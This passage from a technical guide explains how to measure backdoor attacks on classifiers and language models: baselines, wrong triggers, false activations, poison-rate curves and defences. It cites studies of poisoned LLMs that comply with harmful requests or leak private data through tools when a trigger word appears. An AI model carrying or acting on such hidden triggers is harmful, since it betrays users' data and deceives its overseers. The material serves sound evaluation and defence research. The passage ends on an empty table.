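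Part of it could come from how they counted. They define ASR as the share of attacked samples that the model assigns to the target label, but don't say whether they excluded samples that already had that label. If they did not, subtraction would remove most of the error but make the reported difference smaller than the true one. When a share $p$ of the test inputs belongs to the target class, and both models recognise those inputs equally well, the reported difference is $1-p$ times the true one. If 90% of the hate-speech test posts were harmless and "harmless" was the target, a reported gain of 1.49 points would mean a true gain of about 15.

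Another flaw of ASRD is that it takes the absolute value of the difference, so a trigger that drives inputs away from the target class counts as a strong attack. In the masked-image study, one coloured pattern had an ASR of 0.00% on CIFAR-10 against a baseline of 57.61%. Its ASRD would be 57.61, higher than the 41.85 of the pattern with an ASR of 98.89%. An evaluator should keep the sign and report a negative difference as a failed attack.

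The same paper's summary table of differences also lists identical figures for all four writing styles, although the underlying success rates differ. It is safer to compute the differences from the success rates.

### The baseline for untargeted attacks

For an untargeted attack, the baseline is the clean model's error rate on triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues measured it for a version of their road-sign attack in which the yellow square makes the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. The error rates in the table are converted from the accuracies they report.

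| Network | Signs without the square | Signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Backdoored | 13.6% | 98.7% |

The square lowers the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. The backdoored network's 98.7% error rate on signs with the square consists of 10.0 points of ordinary mistakes, 8.0 points that the square causes in an honest network, and 80.7 points that come from the poisoned training. Dividing those 80.7 points by the honest network's 82.0% accuracy on signs with the square gives 98.4%.

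The effect of the square varies between classes. It lowered the honest network's accuracy by 15.7 points on speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 72.6%, but by only 3.8 points on warning signs.

These figures also put an upper limit on the targeted attack's baseline, a number Gu and colleagues do not report. The honestly trained network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it labelled at most 18.7% of them as speed-limit signs. The targeted attack's ASR with this trigger was 90.3%, so subtracting the baseline would give between 71.6 and 90.3 percentage points, and rescaling would give between 88.1% and 90.3%.

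The control matters more when the backdoor is weak. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network on Swedish road signs, as a user who had downloaded it might, and compared it with a clean network retrained in the same way. On ordinary signs, the backdoored network's accuracy was 74.9% and the clean network's was 72.7%. On signs with the trigger, the figures were 61.6% and 70.2%. The backdoored network misclassified 38.4% of the triggered signs, but the clean network misclassified 29.8% of them, so the backdoor accounts for only 8.6 points of the error rate.

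Gu and colleagues point out that the honest network shows no similar drop when the trigger is present, which is true on average but not for every class. On warning signs, the trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 17.3 points (from 68.1% to 50.8%) and the backdoored network's by 22.6 points (from 63.5% to 40.9%), so most of the drop in that class would have happened without a backdoor.

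### Trying the wrong trigger

A low baseline shows that the success comes from the poisoned training, but it doesn't show what the model learned to react to. A model poisoned with one pair of glasses might respond to any glasses, or to anything that covers the eyes. To find out, the evaluator gives the backdoored model inputs with a different trigger and measures how many it assigns to the target class.

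Chen and colleagues call this the attack success rate with a wrong key. They tried other photographs, patterns or pairs of glasses, depending on the attack, and the rate was always 0%, even in tests with real glasses in front of a camera. This is good evidence that their backdoors were specific where the real trigger worked well, but weaker evidence where it hardly worked. With 57 poisoned examples, one attack that used large black-framed glasses had an ASR of only 7.25%, so the wrong glasses were unlikely to succeed often. The target was also one of 1,283 people, so a network that was merely confused by the wrong glasses would rarely have picked that person.

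Nguyen and Tran test their warping attack, WaNet, by replacing the attacker's warp with random warps and measuring how often the network still gives the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the all-to-one model had a clean accuracy of 94.15%, an ASR of 99.55% and an accuracy of 93.55% on randomly warped images, so the random warps lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The test gives only an upper bound on the wrong-trigger rate because it doesn't measure the share of images sent to the target class. If all 645 errors on the 10,000 images were non-target images sent to the target class, the rate would be 645/9,000, or 7.2%.

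The training data included similar random warps with correct labels, so the test measures whether the network learned to classify such images correctly, not how it would respond to an unfamiliar distortion. Nguyen and Tran added those images because models trained without them reacted to pixel-level artefacts left by the warping rather than to the warp itself. Those models also had high clean accuracy and high ASR, so these two metrics could not have revealed the problem. For Nguyen and Tran's earlier Input-Aware attack, the wrong trigger is one made for a different image. They call this the cross-trigger test, and the model should still classify the image correctly.

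The most informative wrong triggers are similar to the real one. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, poisoned a film-review classifier with the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", then added shorter versions of it to reviews outside the target class.

| Sentence added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
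|---|---|---|
| The full trigger | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

The baseline is about 6%, so the backdoor clearly causes the high success rate. But the backdoor also responds to sentences that ordinary reviewers write. Yang and colleagues found that the backdoored model's attention, the weight it gives to each word, was concentrated on the trigger sentence. Part of the sentence was enough to attract most of the attention.

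They call the success rate of a wrong trigger its false triggered rate (FTR), and define the FTR of a real trigger as the average FTR of the fragments of it that people might plausibly use. In practice they use five fragments, and add each one to every test review from outside the target class because too few reviews contain it naturally. Sentence triggers had an average FTR between 55.23% and 99.23% on five datasets of reviews and online posts, while their ASR was at least 95.97% on all five.

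To lower the FTR, Yang and colleagues also trained the model on correctly labelled reviews that contain only some of the trigger words. On the film reviews, this cut the average FTR from 63.85% to 8.35%, while the ASR barely changed (95.97% and 95.66%). A clean model sent around 6% of such reviews to the target class, so false triggering accounts for only about two points of the 8.35%.

The FTR is the chance that a fragment activates the backdoor when it appears in a review, not the chance that an ordinary review activates it. If one eligible review in 1,000 contained "I have watched this movie with my friends", an FTR of 94.41% would mean about one false activation per 1,000 eligible reviews. The attacker's risk of discovery also depends on how often people use such phrases, which Yang and colleagues do not measure.

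### Counting activations without any trigger

A backdoor can also activate on inputs that contain no trigger. For a classifier, the false activation rate is the share of trigger-free inputs from outside the target class that the backdoored model assigns to that class. Ordinary misclassifications contribute to this rate, so the evaluator should compare it with the reference clean model's rate. The rate is informative without this comparison when a clean model would almost never produce the attacker's output, such as a leak of private data.

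*BadNets* ruled out accidental triggers in its dataset before training. Gu and colleagues put their digit trigger in the bottom right corner of the image after checking that this corner was always dark in the clean images. A user's own scan might still have a bright speck there.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures false activations for a backdoor in language models that use software tools. The backdoor makes the model send out private data when a query contains certain ordinary words. The evaluation used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose queries for each configuration. With a one-word trigger, the three models had false activation rates between 0.8% and 1.2%. The rates fell to 0.2% or 0.3% with two words and to 0.1% with five, while the ASR stayed above 94% throughout.

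Even these low rates can mean that most activations are accidental. If one query in 10,000 carries the trigger, a false activation rate of 0.2% produces about 20 accidental leaks for each deliberate one, and each of them is a chance for someone to notice. The figures are also based on few events, since 0.1% of 5,000 queries is only five. General-purpose queries are an easy test, because few of them resemble the trigger. (Language models also need tests with near-triggers.)

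*MEGen* (2024), which plants a backdoor in a language model by editing its weights, reports a "false triggered rate" of at most 1.4% across five datasets, and below 0.5% in most cases. It measures this rate on ordinary inputs with no trigger, whereas Yang and colleagues use the same name for the rate on inputs that contain fragments of the trigger. The 1.4% is therefore not evidence that *MEGen*'s backdoor is more specific than a sentence trigger with an FTR of 63.85%.

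Subtracting the false activation rate from the ASR measures how much the trigger changes the backdoored model's output. It cannot replace subtracting the baseline, because the difference still includes the effect the trigger would have on an honest network. In the road-sign example, adding the square raised the backdoored network's error rate by 85.1 points, but it also raised the honest network's by 8.0.

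### When a paper leaves the controls out

These corrections require controls, but most published tables may contain only clean accuracy and ASR. *Low-ASR Backdoors* describes those two as the common metrics, and its formula for ASR involves only one model. Three other 2026 papers include controls. *Space Over Statistic* measures the baseline for each class pair, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also measures both metrics on a clean model, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports false activations. Four papers are too few to show how common the omission is, but they show that including controls is practical. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each used a control as early as 2017.

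A missing clean-model baseline matters little when the ASR is high and the trigger is small. Wu and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network made 635 errors on 10,000 test images. If a small patch left its predictions unchanged, at most 635 of the 9,000 eligible images, or 7.1%, could reach the target class without a backdoor. An ASR of 99% would be at least 91.9 points above that baseline. This limit doesn't hold for triggers that cover much of an image or rewrite a sentence, because the clean model may make many more errors on triggered inputs than on ordinary ones.

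It also gives little reassurance when the ASR is low. *Low-ASR Backdoors* studies attacks that deliberately reduce their success rate to exploit defences designed for high rates. If such an attack had an ASR of 10% on the same network, the baseline could be anywhere from zero to 7.1%. Without a clean model's result on the same triggered inputs, a reader could not tell whether the backdoor caused nearly all of those successes or less than a third.

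## Plotting both metrics against poison rate

One pair of clean accuracy and ASR values describes a model trained at a single poison rate. An attack with an ASR of 99% at a poison rate of 10% might still reach 95% at 0.1%, or might fail entirely. To find out, the evaluator trains models at several poison rates and plots both metrics against the rate.

### What the rate is a share of

An attacker can swap clean training examples for poisoned ones or add poisoned ones to the set. With $N$ clean examples to start with and $m$ poisoned ones, the poison rate is

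$$\rho_{replaced} = \frac{m}{N} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho_{added} = \frac{m}{N+m}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker who replaces 5,000 of them has a poison rate of 10%. An attacker who adds 5,000 images instead has a rate of 5,000/55,000, or 9.1%, though researchers who divide by the size of the original set would also report 10%.

Gu and colleagues add triggered copies to the MNIST training set and choose their number as a fraction $p$ of the original set, where $p$ can be as high as 1. The copies' share of the final set is smaller than $p$, and the gap widens as $p$ rises. At $p = 0.5$ the copies make up a third of the final set, and at $p = 1$ they make up half. Gu and colleagues describe their plot of error against poison in terms of the fraction of backdoored images in the training dataset, which could mean either $p$ or the share of the final set.

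Replacing and adding also affect clean accuracy differently. Replacing 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set leaves 45,000 clean images, so part of any drop in clean accuracy may come from the missing 5,000. Training a second clean model on only those 45,000 shows how large that part is. Adding 5,000 poisoned images keeps all 50,000 clean ones but makes each pass through the data 10% longer.

In a clean-label attack, all the poisoned images come from the target class, so an overall poison rate of 5% in a balanced ten-class set means that half of the target class is poisoned. The overall rate cannot exceed 10% in such a set, or 1% on CIFAR-100. The write-up should therefore also give the share of the target class that is poisoned.

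Wu and colleagues ran two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 5% and 10%. If those rates are shares of the whole training set, every training image of the target class carried the trigger at 10%. A network trained this way might misclassify target-class images that lack the trigger, but even if it misclassified all of them, overall clean accuracy would fall by at most about ten points. The plot therefore needs a separate line for clean accuracy on the target class.

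### Why the number of poisoned examples belongs beside the rate

A poison rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker needed 50 examples or 50,000. For language models, at least, the number seems to matter more than the rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

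The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. A plot against poison rate would show the same 250 documents at two rates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and the large model would look far easier to poison. The curves nearly coincide when plotted against the number of documents. To separate the effects of model size and data size, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text and got similar results.

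The vertical axis of that plot shows how much the trigger raises the perplexity of the model's output, not ASR. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, and Souly and colleagues treat a rise above 50 as a successful attack. They do plot ASR in their experiments on fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from a further, smaller dataset. In one of these, a trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer English questions in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

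They also fitted formulas to their curves. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The exact formula deserves little weight, since its inventors warn that many others would behave similarly over the range they studied. The experiment also changes two things at once. Every dataset contains as many harmful requests with refusals as it does poisoned examples, so each step along the horizontal axis also adds a lesson in refusing.

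The number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack stays nearly constant when the poison is spread evenly through training and the other settings stay fixed. On GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90. When 100,000 clean examples followed all the poisoned ones, the Llama model's ASR fell almost to zero, however many poisoned examples it had seen. Image classifiers may also behave differently from language models. Reporting the training-set size is still useful because it lets a reader convert a poison rate into a count and check either hypothesis.

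### The standard figure

The usual figure plots ASR and clean accuracy as two lines against the poison rate. Gu and colleagues drew an early version for MNIST, with error rates in place of accuracies. As the share of backdoored images grew, the error on triggered images (measured against the attacker's labels) fell and the error on clean images rose. They note that the attack succeeds even when backdoored images are only 10% of the training set, though that is a high poison rate by later standards.

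Chen and colleagues used far less poisoned data. The table shows one of their attacks on a face-recognition network, in which they blend a Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs. The blend ratio $\alpha$ is 0.02 in the training images, so the cartoon is almost invisible. The two ASR columns are for stronger blends at test time.

| Poisoned images | ASR, test blend 0.2 | ASR, test blend 0.1 | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
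|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | not reported | 97.83% | 0 |
| 115 | 83.00% | 37.26% | 97.26% | 0.57 |
| 230 | 91.79% | 48.03% | 97.19% | 0.64 |
| 577 | 99.89% | 92.96% | 97.13% | 0.70 |
| 1,154 | 99.92% | 94.01% | 95.59% | 2.24 |

Up to 577 images, adding poison raised the ASR greatly with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Doubling the poison from 577 to 1,154 images raised the ASR at the stronger blend by only 0.03 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.54 points. This drop may be partly due to the cartoon being so faint that the network has to learn the wrong label for photographs that look nearly normal. With a training blend of 0.05, accuracy at 1,154 images was 97.22%.

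The clean accuracy values in this table would look flat on an axis from 0 to 100%, even though the error rate roughly doubles from 2.17% to 4.41%. The clean accuracy drop is easier to see in a separate panel with its own scale, aligned with the ASR panel.

The counts in the table are almost exactly 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, the number of images the network sees in each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues draw 90 photographs of each of 1,283 people per pass to keep the classes balanced. The full dataset has about 600,000 images, so the 115 poisoned images are 0.1% of the images in a pass and 0.02% of the dataset. Copying either rate without the count could mislead readers by a factor of five.

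A curve also applies only to the network it was measured on. Chen and colleagues repeated some attacks on a second face-recognition model, keeping its pre-trained layers and retraining only the last. The Hello Kitty trigger, with a training blend of 0.05, had an ASR of 95.70% with 230 poisoned images on the first network and 92.70% with 1,154 on the second. A random-noise pattern, by contrast, had a higher ASR on the second network with fewer images. Its ASR was 97.43% with 115 images on the first network, the smallest number they tried there, and 99.86% with 11 on the second.

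Some figures would benefit from a third line for wrong triggers, since the backdoor may become less precise as the poison rate rises. Wu and colleagues moved a patch to other corners of the image, or changed the strength of a blended pattern, and found that these altered triggers generally activated the backdoor more readily at higher poison rates. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues on Pythia, an open language model, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but made the model respond to some phrases that only resembled the trigger.

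### Saturation

ASR cannot exceed 100%, so attacks of very different strength look alike once the poison rate is high enough. The table gives invented results for two all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, both of which replace training images.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | ASR of attack A | ASR of attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 0.03% | 15 | 25% | 1% |
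| 0.1% | 50 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 97% | 28% |
| 1% | 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Attacks A and B tie at a 10% poison rate, so a paper that tested only at that rate would find no difference between them. But A reaches an ASR of 90% with 50 poisoned images, while B needs 500. An attacker who could add only 100 images to the dataset would usually succeed with A and almost never with B.

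Chen and colleagues found a gap of this size in their experiments. They faintly blended glasses into training photographs. Medium-sized purple sunglasses reached an ASR above 90% with 57 poisoned images, while medium black-framed glasses reached only 22.13% with 115. They estimate that the black frames need ten times as many images, perhaps because the sunglasses cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair they tried had an ASR above 90%.

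A low rate can also separate attacks that differ in what the network must learn. At 0.2% poison, Wang and colleagues measured a 44-point gap between attacks with one target class and ten. But at a rate too low for either attack to work, both stay at the baseline, and the comparison is as uninformative as it is at saturation. A useful set of rates includes some where the attack fails, some where it saturates and several in between. The right range depends on the attack, so a coarse first sweep with one model per rate can save training time.

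### Logarithmic axes and the zero-poison point

The differences in the invented table occur mostly at poison rates below 1%, which take up only the first tenth of a linear axis running to 10%. Three of the five rates in BackdoorBench (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) also fall within that tenth. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width. It also makes the two attacks easy to compare, because attack B's curve looks like attack A's moved to the right by a factor of ten.

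A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so evaluators tend to leave out the zero-poison point, which is the most informative one. It represents the reference clean model, whose clean accuracy is the level from which the drop is measured and whose ASR is the baseline success rate. The figure can show both values as dashed horizontal lines or as separate points to the left of a break in the axis. Without them, readers might mistake a flat ASR curve at 53% for a moderately successful attack, when a clean model would have an ASR of 50% on the same triggered inputs. This mistake nearly occurred in the masked-image study.

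A linear axis for the number of poisoned examples can include zero. Souly and colleagues used one when they varied the learning rate, testing 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 180 poisoned examples.

### Runs, error bars and epochs

ASR varies most between seeds where the curve is steep, because a small change in training can decide whether the model learns the backdoor. It varies little at saturation, so extra runs are most useful in the steep middle of the curve. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues ran most settings twice, but ran those with 30 to 60 poisoned examples three times because the results varied more. With 100,000 examples, where each run costs more, they ran most settings once.

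Error bars mean different things in different plots, even in the same paper. For the models trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues shade the range from the lowest to the highest of three runs. In a plot for Pythia they use 95% confidence intervals over three seeds, and for Llama they plot every run as a dot and highlight the median of five. The lowest-to-highest range can only widen with more runs, so two such bands are comparable only if they cover the same number of runs. Plotting every run as a dot is the safest choice when some runs succeed and others fail.

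An evaluator can reduce the noise from the random choice of poisoned images by making each smaller poisoned set a subset of the next larger one, so that neighbouring points on a curve differ only in the images added. Repeating the curve with a fresh choice of images shows how much that choice affects the results.

The curve also changes shape if the evaluator measures each model at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the highest ASR instead of the last one. Suppose that at a low poison rate, ASR has a standard deviation of 8 points across the last ten epochs. If the epochs vary independently, the best of the ten will be about 12 points above their average. At saturation, where the standard deviation might be 0.1 points, choosing the best epoch adds almost nothing. This choice therefore raises the steep part of the curve and makes the attack seem to need less poison than it does.

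Picking the best epoch for each metric separately is a poor choice, because no single model may have achieved both the reported attack success rate and the reported clean accuracy. The last epoch is a sound default, and so is the checkpoint the victim would keep, provided the evaluator applies the same rule at every poison rate.

Further training on clean data can change how attacks rank by ASR. Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in Pythia with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, until the ASR was close to 100% for each, and then trained on clean text only. The ASR declined for all three. With one mixture, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have reversed their ranking.

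### Reducing a curve to one number

The most useful summary is the lowest poison rate, or the smallest number of poisoned examples, at which the ASR reaches a set level. In the invented example, attack A first reaches 90% ASR at a poison rate of 0.1%, and attack B at 1%. The level should depend on what the attacker needs, and it must appear with the result because papers use different levels. Chen and colleagues highlight settings with an ASR above 90%, while the range of 50 to 90 poisoned examples for GPT-3.5-turbo is for an ASR of 80%.

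If ASR reaches the level between two tested rates, the evaluator has to interpolate, and the result depends on whether the rate axis is linear or logarithmic. Attack B has an ASR of 28% at a rate of 0.3% and 90% at 1%. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at a rate of 0.55% on a linear axis and 0.46% on a logarithmic one, a difference of about 45 images. Reporting the two tested rates on either side of the level is often simpler.

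Some ASR curves never reach the target level. The all-to-all version of WaNet on CelebA had an ASR of 78.58%, close to the limit set by the network's clean accuracy, so more poison could hardly have raised it to 90%. The correct entry is then "not reached at rates up to 10%", and extrapolating beyond the tested range is guesswork. The lowest poison rate that reaches the target also doesn't account for clean accuracy unless the evaluator adds a condition, such as a drop in clean accuracy of no more than one point.

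The average ASR over all tested rates depends on which rates the evaluator chose. Over the seven non-zero rates in the invented table, attack A averages 73% and attack B 46%. Over only the three highest rates, the averages are 99% and 96%, so most of A's advantage disappears.

Reporting a single lowest poison rate assumes that the ASR rises steadily with the poison rate, but this assumption can fail after a defence. Wu and colleagues plotted ASR at the five BackdoorBench rates for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, both without a defence and after each of a series of defences. Without a defence, the curves mostly rise. After several defences that fine-tune the backdoored model on a small set of clean images, the ASR rises up to a medium poison rate and then falls, so poisoning 10% of the data may give a lower ASR than poisoning 5%.

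Their explanation is that a lightly poisoned model already fits the clean images well, so fine-tuning changes it little. Before fine-tuning, the model classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at 5% poison, but only 92% at 10%. In their account, the larger errors led to larger changes in the weights, which disturbed the backdoor. This is plausible, but accuracy at two poison rates is weak evidence for it.

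A second defence, called ABL, looks for poisoned images by how quickly the network learns them, then trains the network to forget them. Wu and colleagues tested it against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 5%, none of the 500 images it singled out were poisoned, so the defence could not work, but at 10% all 500 were. For a defended model, the whole curve is more informative than any threshold, and if the curve crosses the level twice, the evaluator should report both crossings.

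### Plotting attack success against clean accuracy drop

An evaluator can also plot the two metrics against each other to show the trade-off between them, with the clean accuracy drop on the horizontal axis, the ASR on the vertical axis and one point per setting. The best place for an attacker is the top left corner, where the ASR is high and the drop is small. The settings can be poison rates, trigger sizes or anything else the attacker controls.

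Gu and colleagues provide data for such a plot, though they varied a setting other than the poison rate. In their road-sign network, they found groups of neurons (the network's internal units) that respond only to the trigger. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor $k$, then repeated the retraining on Swedish signs. As $k$ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. The attack is untargeted, so the attacker wants low accuracy on triggered signs. The third column gives the drop from the clean network's 72.7%.

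| Strength $k$ | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy drop (points) | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap between the accuracies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | −2.2 | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 1.4 | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 4.4 | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 7.4 | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 10.3 | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 11.9 | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 13.3 | 30.8% | 28.6 |

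Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and accuracy on triggered signs by 11.9 points. Beyond $k = 50$, the gap between the two accuracies stays near 28 points, so raising $k$ further lowers accuracy on all signs about equally and no longer makes the backdoor more selective. In a plot of triggered accuracy alone, the attack would appear to be still improving.

Gu and colleagues highlight $k = 20$, where they say a 3% drop in clean accuracy comes with a drop of more than 25% in accuracy on triggered signs. The second drop is measured from the clean network's 70.2% accuracy on triggered signs. Measured from the same network, clean accuracy drops by 4.4 points, not 3.

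Pang and colleagues argue that ASR and clean accuracy drop at one setting don't fully describe an attack, because they don't show how well it can trade one for the other. Accepting a slightly larger drop may raise ASR a great deal with one method and very little with another. They vary the share of triggered images in the training data, keep only settings with a drop of at most 3%, and rescale each attack's ASRs and drops to run from 0 to 1. They then plot the rescaled ASR against the rescaled drop and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). A straight diagonal, on which ASR rises in proportion to the drop, has an area of 0.5.

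All seven attacks in the plot had areas under the curve between 0.837 and 0.966, so each gained most of its ASR with a small part of its total loss of clean accuracy. The paper's text and figure disagree about IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together. According to the text, a smaller area means a better trade-off for the attacker, and IMC has the smallest. The figure's legend gives IMC 0.966, the largest. With ASR on the vertical axis, a curve that rises steeply with almost no loss of clean accuracy has an area close to 1, so the legend makes sense and the text appears to have the direction reversed.

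The rescaling creates a bigger problem because it removes the actual levels of both metrics. An attack whose ASR climbs from 10% to 12% can have the same rescaled curve as one that climbs from 10% to 100%. In the figure by Pang and colleagues, the BadNets attack and an attack with a movable trigger both have an area of 0.852. Elsewhere in the paper, with the same dataset, trigger size and transparency, the BadNets attack has an ASR of 72.4% and the movable trigger 11.5%, barely above the 10% that random guessing would give on ten classes. A plot of the unscaled values, with the poison rate beside each point, would show both the trade-off and that one of the two attacks hardly works.

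## Using the two metrics to compare attacks and judge defences

If one attack has a higher ASR than another and at least the same clean accuracy, it is better under the conditions of the test. Often, though, the attack with the higher ASR has lower clean accuracy. To rank the two, an evaluator has to decide how much loss of clean accuracy to accept for the higher ASR. Defences raise the same problem, because a defence that lowers ASR may also lower clean accuracy.

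### When one attack beats another outright

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks on the same network design (ResNet18). The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results, for which the reference clean model had a clean accuracy of 73.3%.

| Attack | Poison rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 72.9% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
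| WaNet | 5% | 66.8% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 73.6% | 88.6% |
| Grond | 0.7% | 74.7% | 58.7% |

BadNets beats WaNet on both metrics, with 6.1 points more clean accuracy and a slightly higher ASR. BadNets and BppAttack, whose trigger is a coarser rounding of the pixel colours, differ by 0.1 points on each metric, or about ten test images, so they are effectively tied.

Ranking WaNet against Grond, a clean-label attack, requires a value judgement. WaNet's ASR is 41.1 points higher and its clean accuracy is 7.9 points lower, so it is the better choice only if the attacker values a point of clean accuracy less than 5.2 points of ASR. Often the attacker's situation decides the choice without this comparison. For example, a user who requires 70% accuracy will reject the WaNet model, and an attacker who needs an ASR of 90% cannot use Grond.

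An attack that beats another on both metrics may lose on both with a different network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, BppAttack had 94.4% clean accuracy and 99.8% ASR, compared with 94.0% and 53.9% for Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make the network represent triggered images much like ordinary ones. With ViT-Small, a different type of network, Adap-Blend had 79.93% clean accuracy and 83.51% ASR, compared with 79.29% and 3.47% for BppAttack.

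The poison rate can also change which attack has the higher ASR. At a poison rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch, a patch version of the same adaptive attack, had an ASR of only 30.1%, far below BppAttack's. But Adap-Patch reached 92.2% at a poison rate of 0.3%, while BppAttack reached 69.5% at 2%.

Another attack, DFST, had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.0%) and an ASR of 100%, but it assumes the attacker has more control over training than BadNets requires. Tajalli and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking. They recommend that every evaluation report the threat model (what the attacker can see and change) and the poison rate alongside clean accuracy and ASR.

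### Four numbers for a repaired model

Some defences try to repair a backdoored network by removing the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Judging such a defence requires measuring clean accuracy and ASR before and after the repair. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports all four measurements for ten attacks. The table gives its results for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10.

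| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 93.44% | 97.71% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 92.48% | 82.22% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.57% | 8.32% |
| FT-SAM | 92.44% | 4.91% |
| ABL | 74.31% | 0.10% |

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. It beats plain fine-tuning on both metrics. FT-SAM, the paper's own method, is a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights more. Its accuracy is 0.13 points lower than fine-pruning's, a difference of 13 test images, but its ASR is 3.41 points lower, so most users would prefer it. ABL has the lowest ASR but loses 19 points of accuracy, so choosing it would make sense only if a successful attack would be very harmful.

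The numbers from before the repair matter because a final ASR of 5% is little improvement if the attack started at 6%. But the starting clean accuracy may already be low. One clean-label attack in the same study left the backdoored model at 84.55%, while Wu and colleagues' clean network of the same design scored 93.65%. A defence that kept accuracy at 84.55% would show no loss, even though the model would still be about nine points less accurate than the clean one. The accuracy of the reference clean model is therefore a useful fifth number.

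An average over attacks can hide a defence's failures. The ten attacks had an average ASR of 21.72% against fine-pruning. Eight had an ASR of at most 21.32%, but the other two reached 67.73% and 78.72%. A user faces one attack at a time, so papers should report the worst result alongside the average.

Some defences leave the model unchanged and reject suspicious-looking inputs, so the evaluator has to decide how to count the rejections. Suppose a model labels 9,300 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and a detector rejects 1,000 images, half of which the model would have labelled correctly. If the evaluator drops the rejected images, accuracy rises from 93.0% to 97.8% (8,800/9,000). If rejections count as errors, it falls to 88.0%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) counts them as errors, so rejecting inputs can never raise clean accuracy. A rejected triggered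 input likewise does not count as a successful attack.

### Recovered accuracy

A low ASR after a defence shows that the attacker no longer gets the label he wants, but not that the model gets triggered inputs right. Recovered accuracy (R-ACC) measures this. In the notation used for ASR, it is

$$\mathrm{R\text{-}ACC} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(T(x_i)) = y_i]$$

On eligible inputs, recovered accuracy (R-ACC) and ASR add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share that the model assigns to neither the true class nor the attacker's target. If a defence leaves an ASR of 2% and an R-ACC of 60%, then 38% of these inputs still get a wrong label other than the attacker's, and the model mislabels 40% in total.

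In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report recovered accuracy for several defences. The table compares fine-pruning with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Attack and dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Third class |
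|---|---|---|---|---|---|
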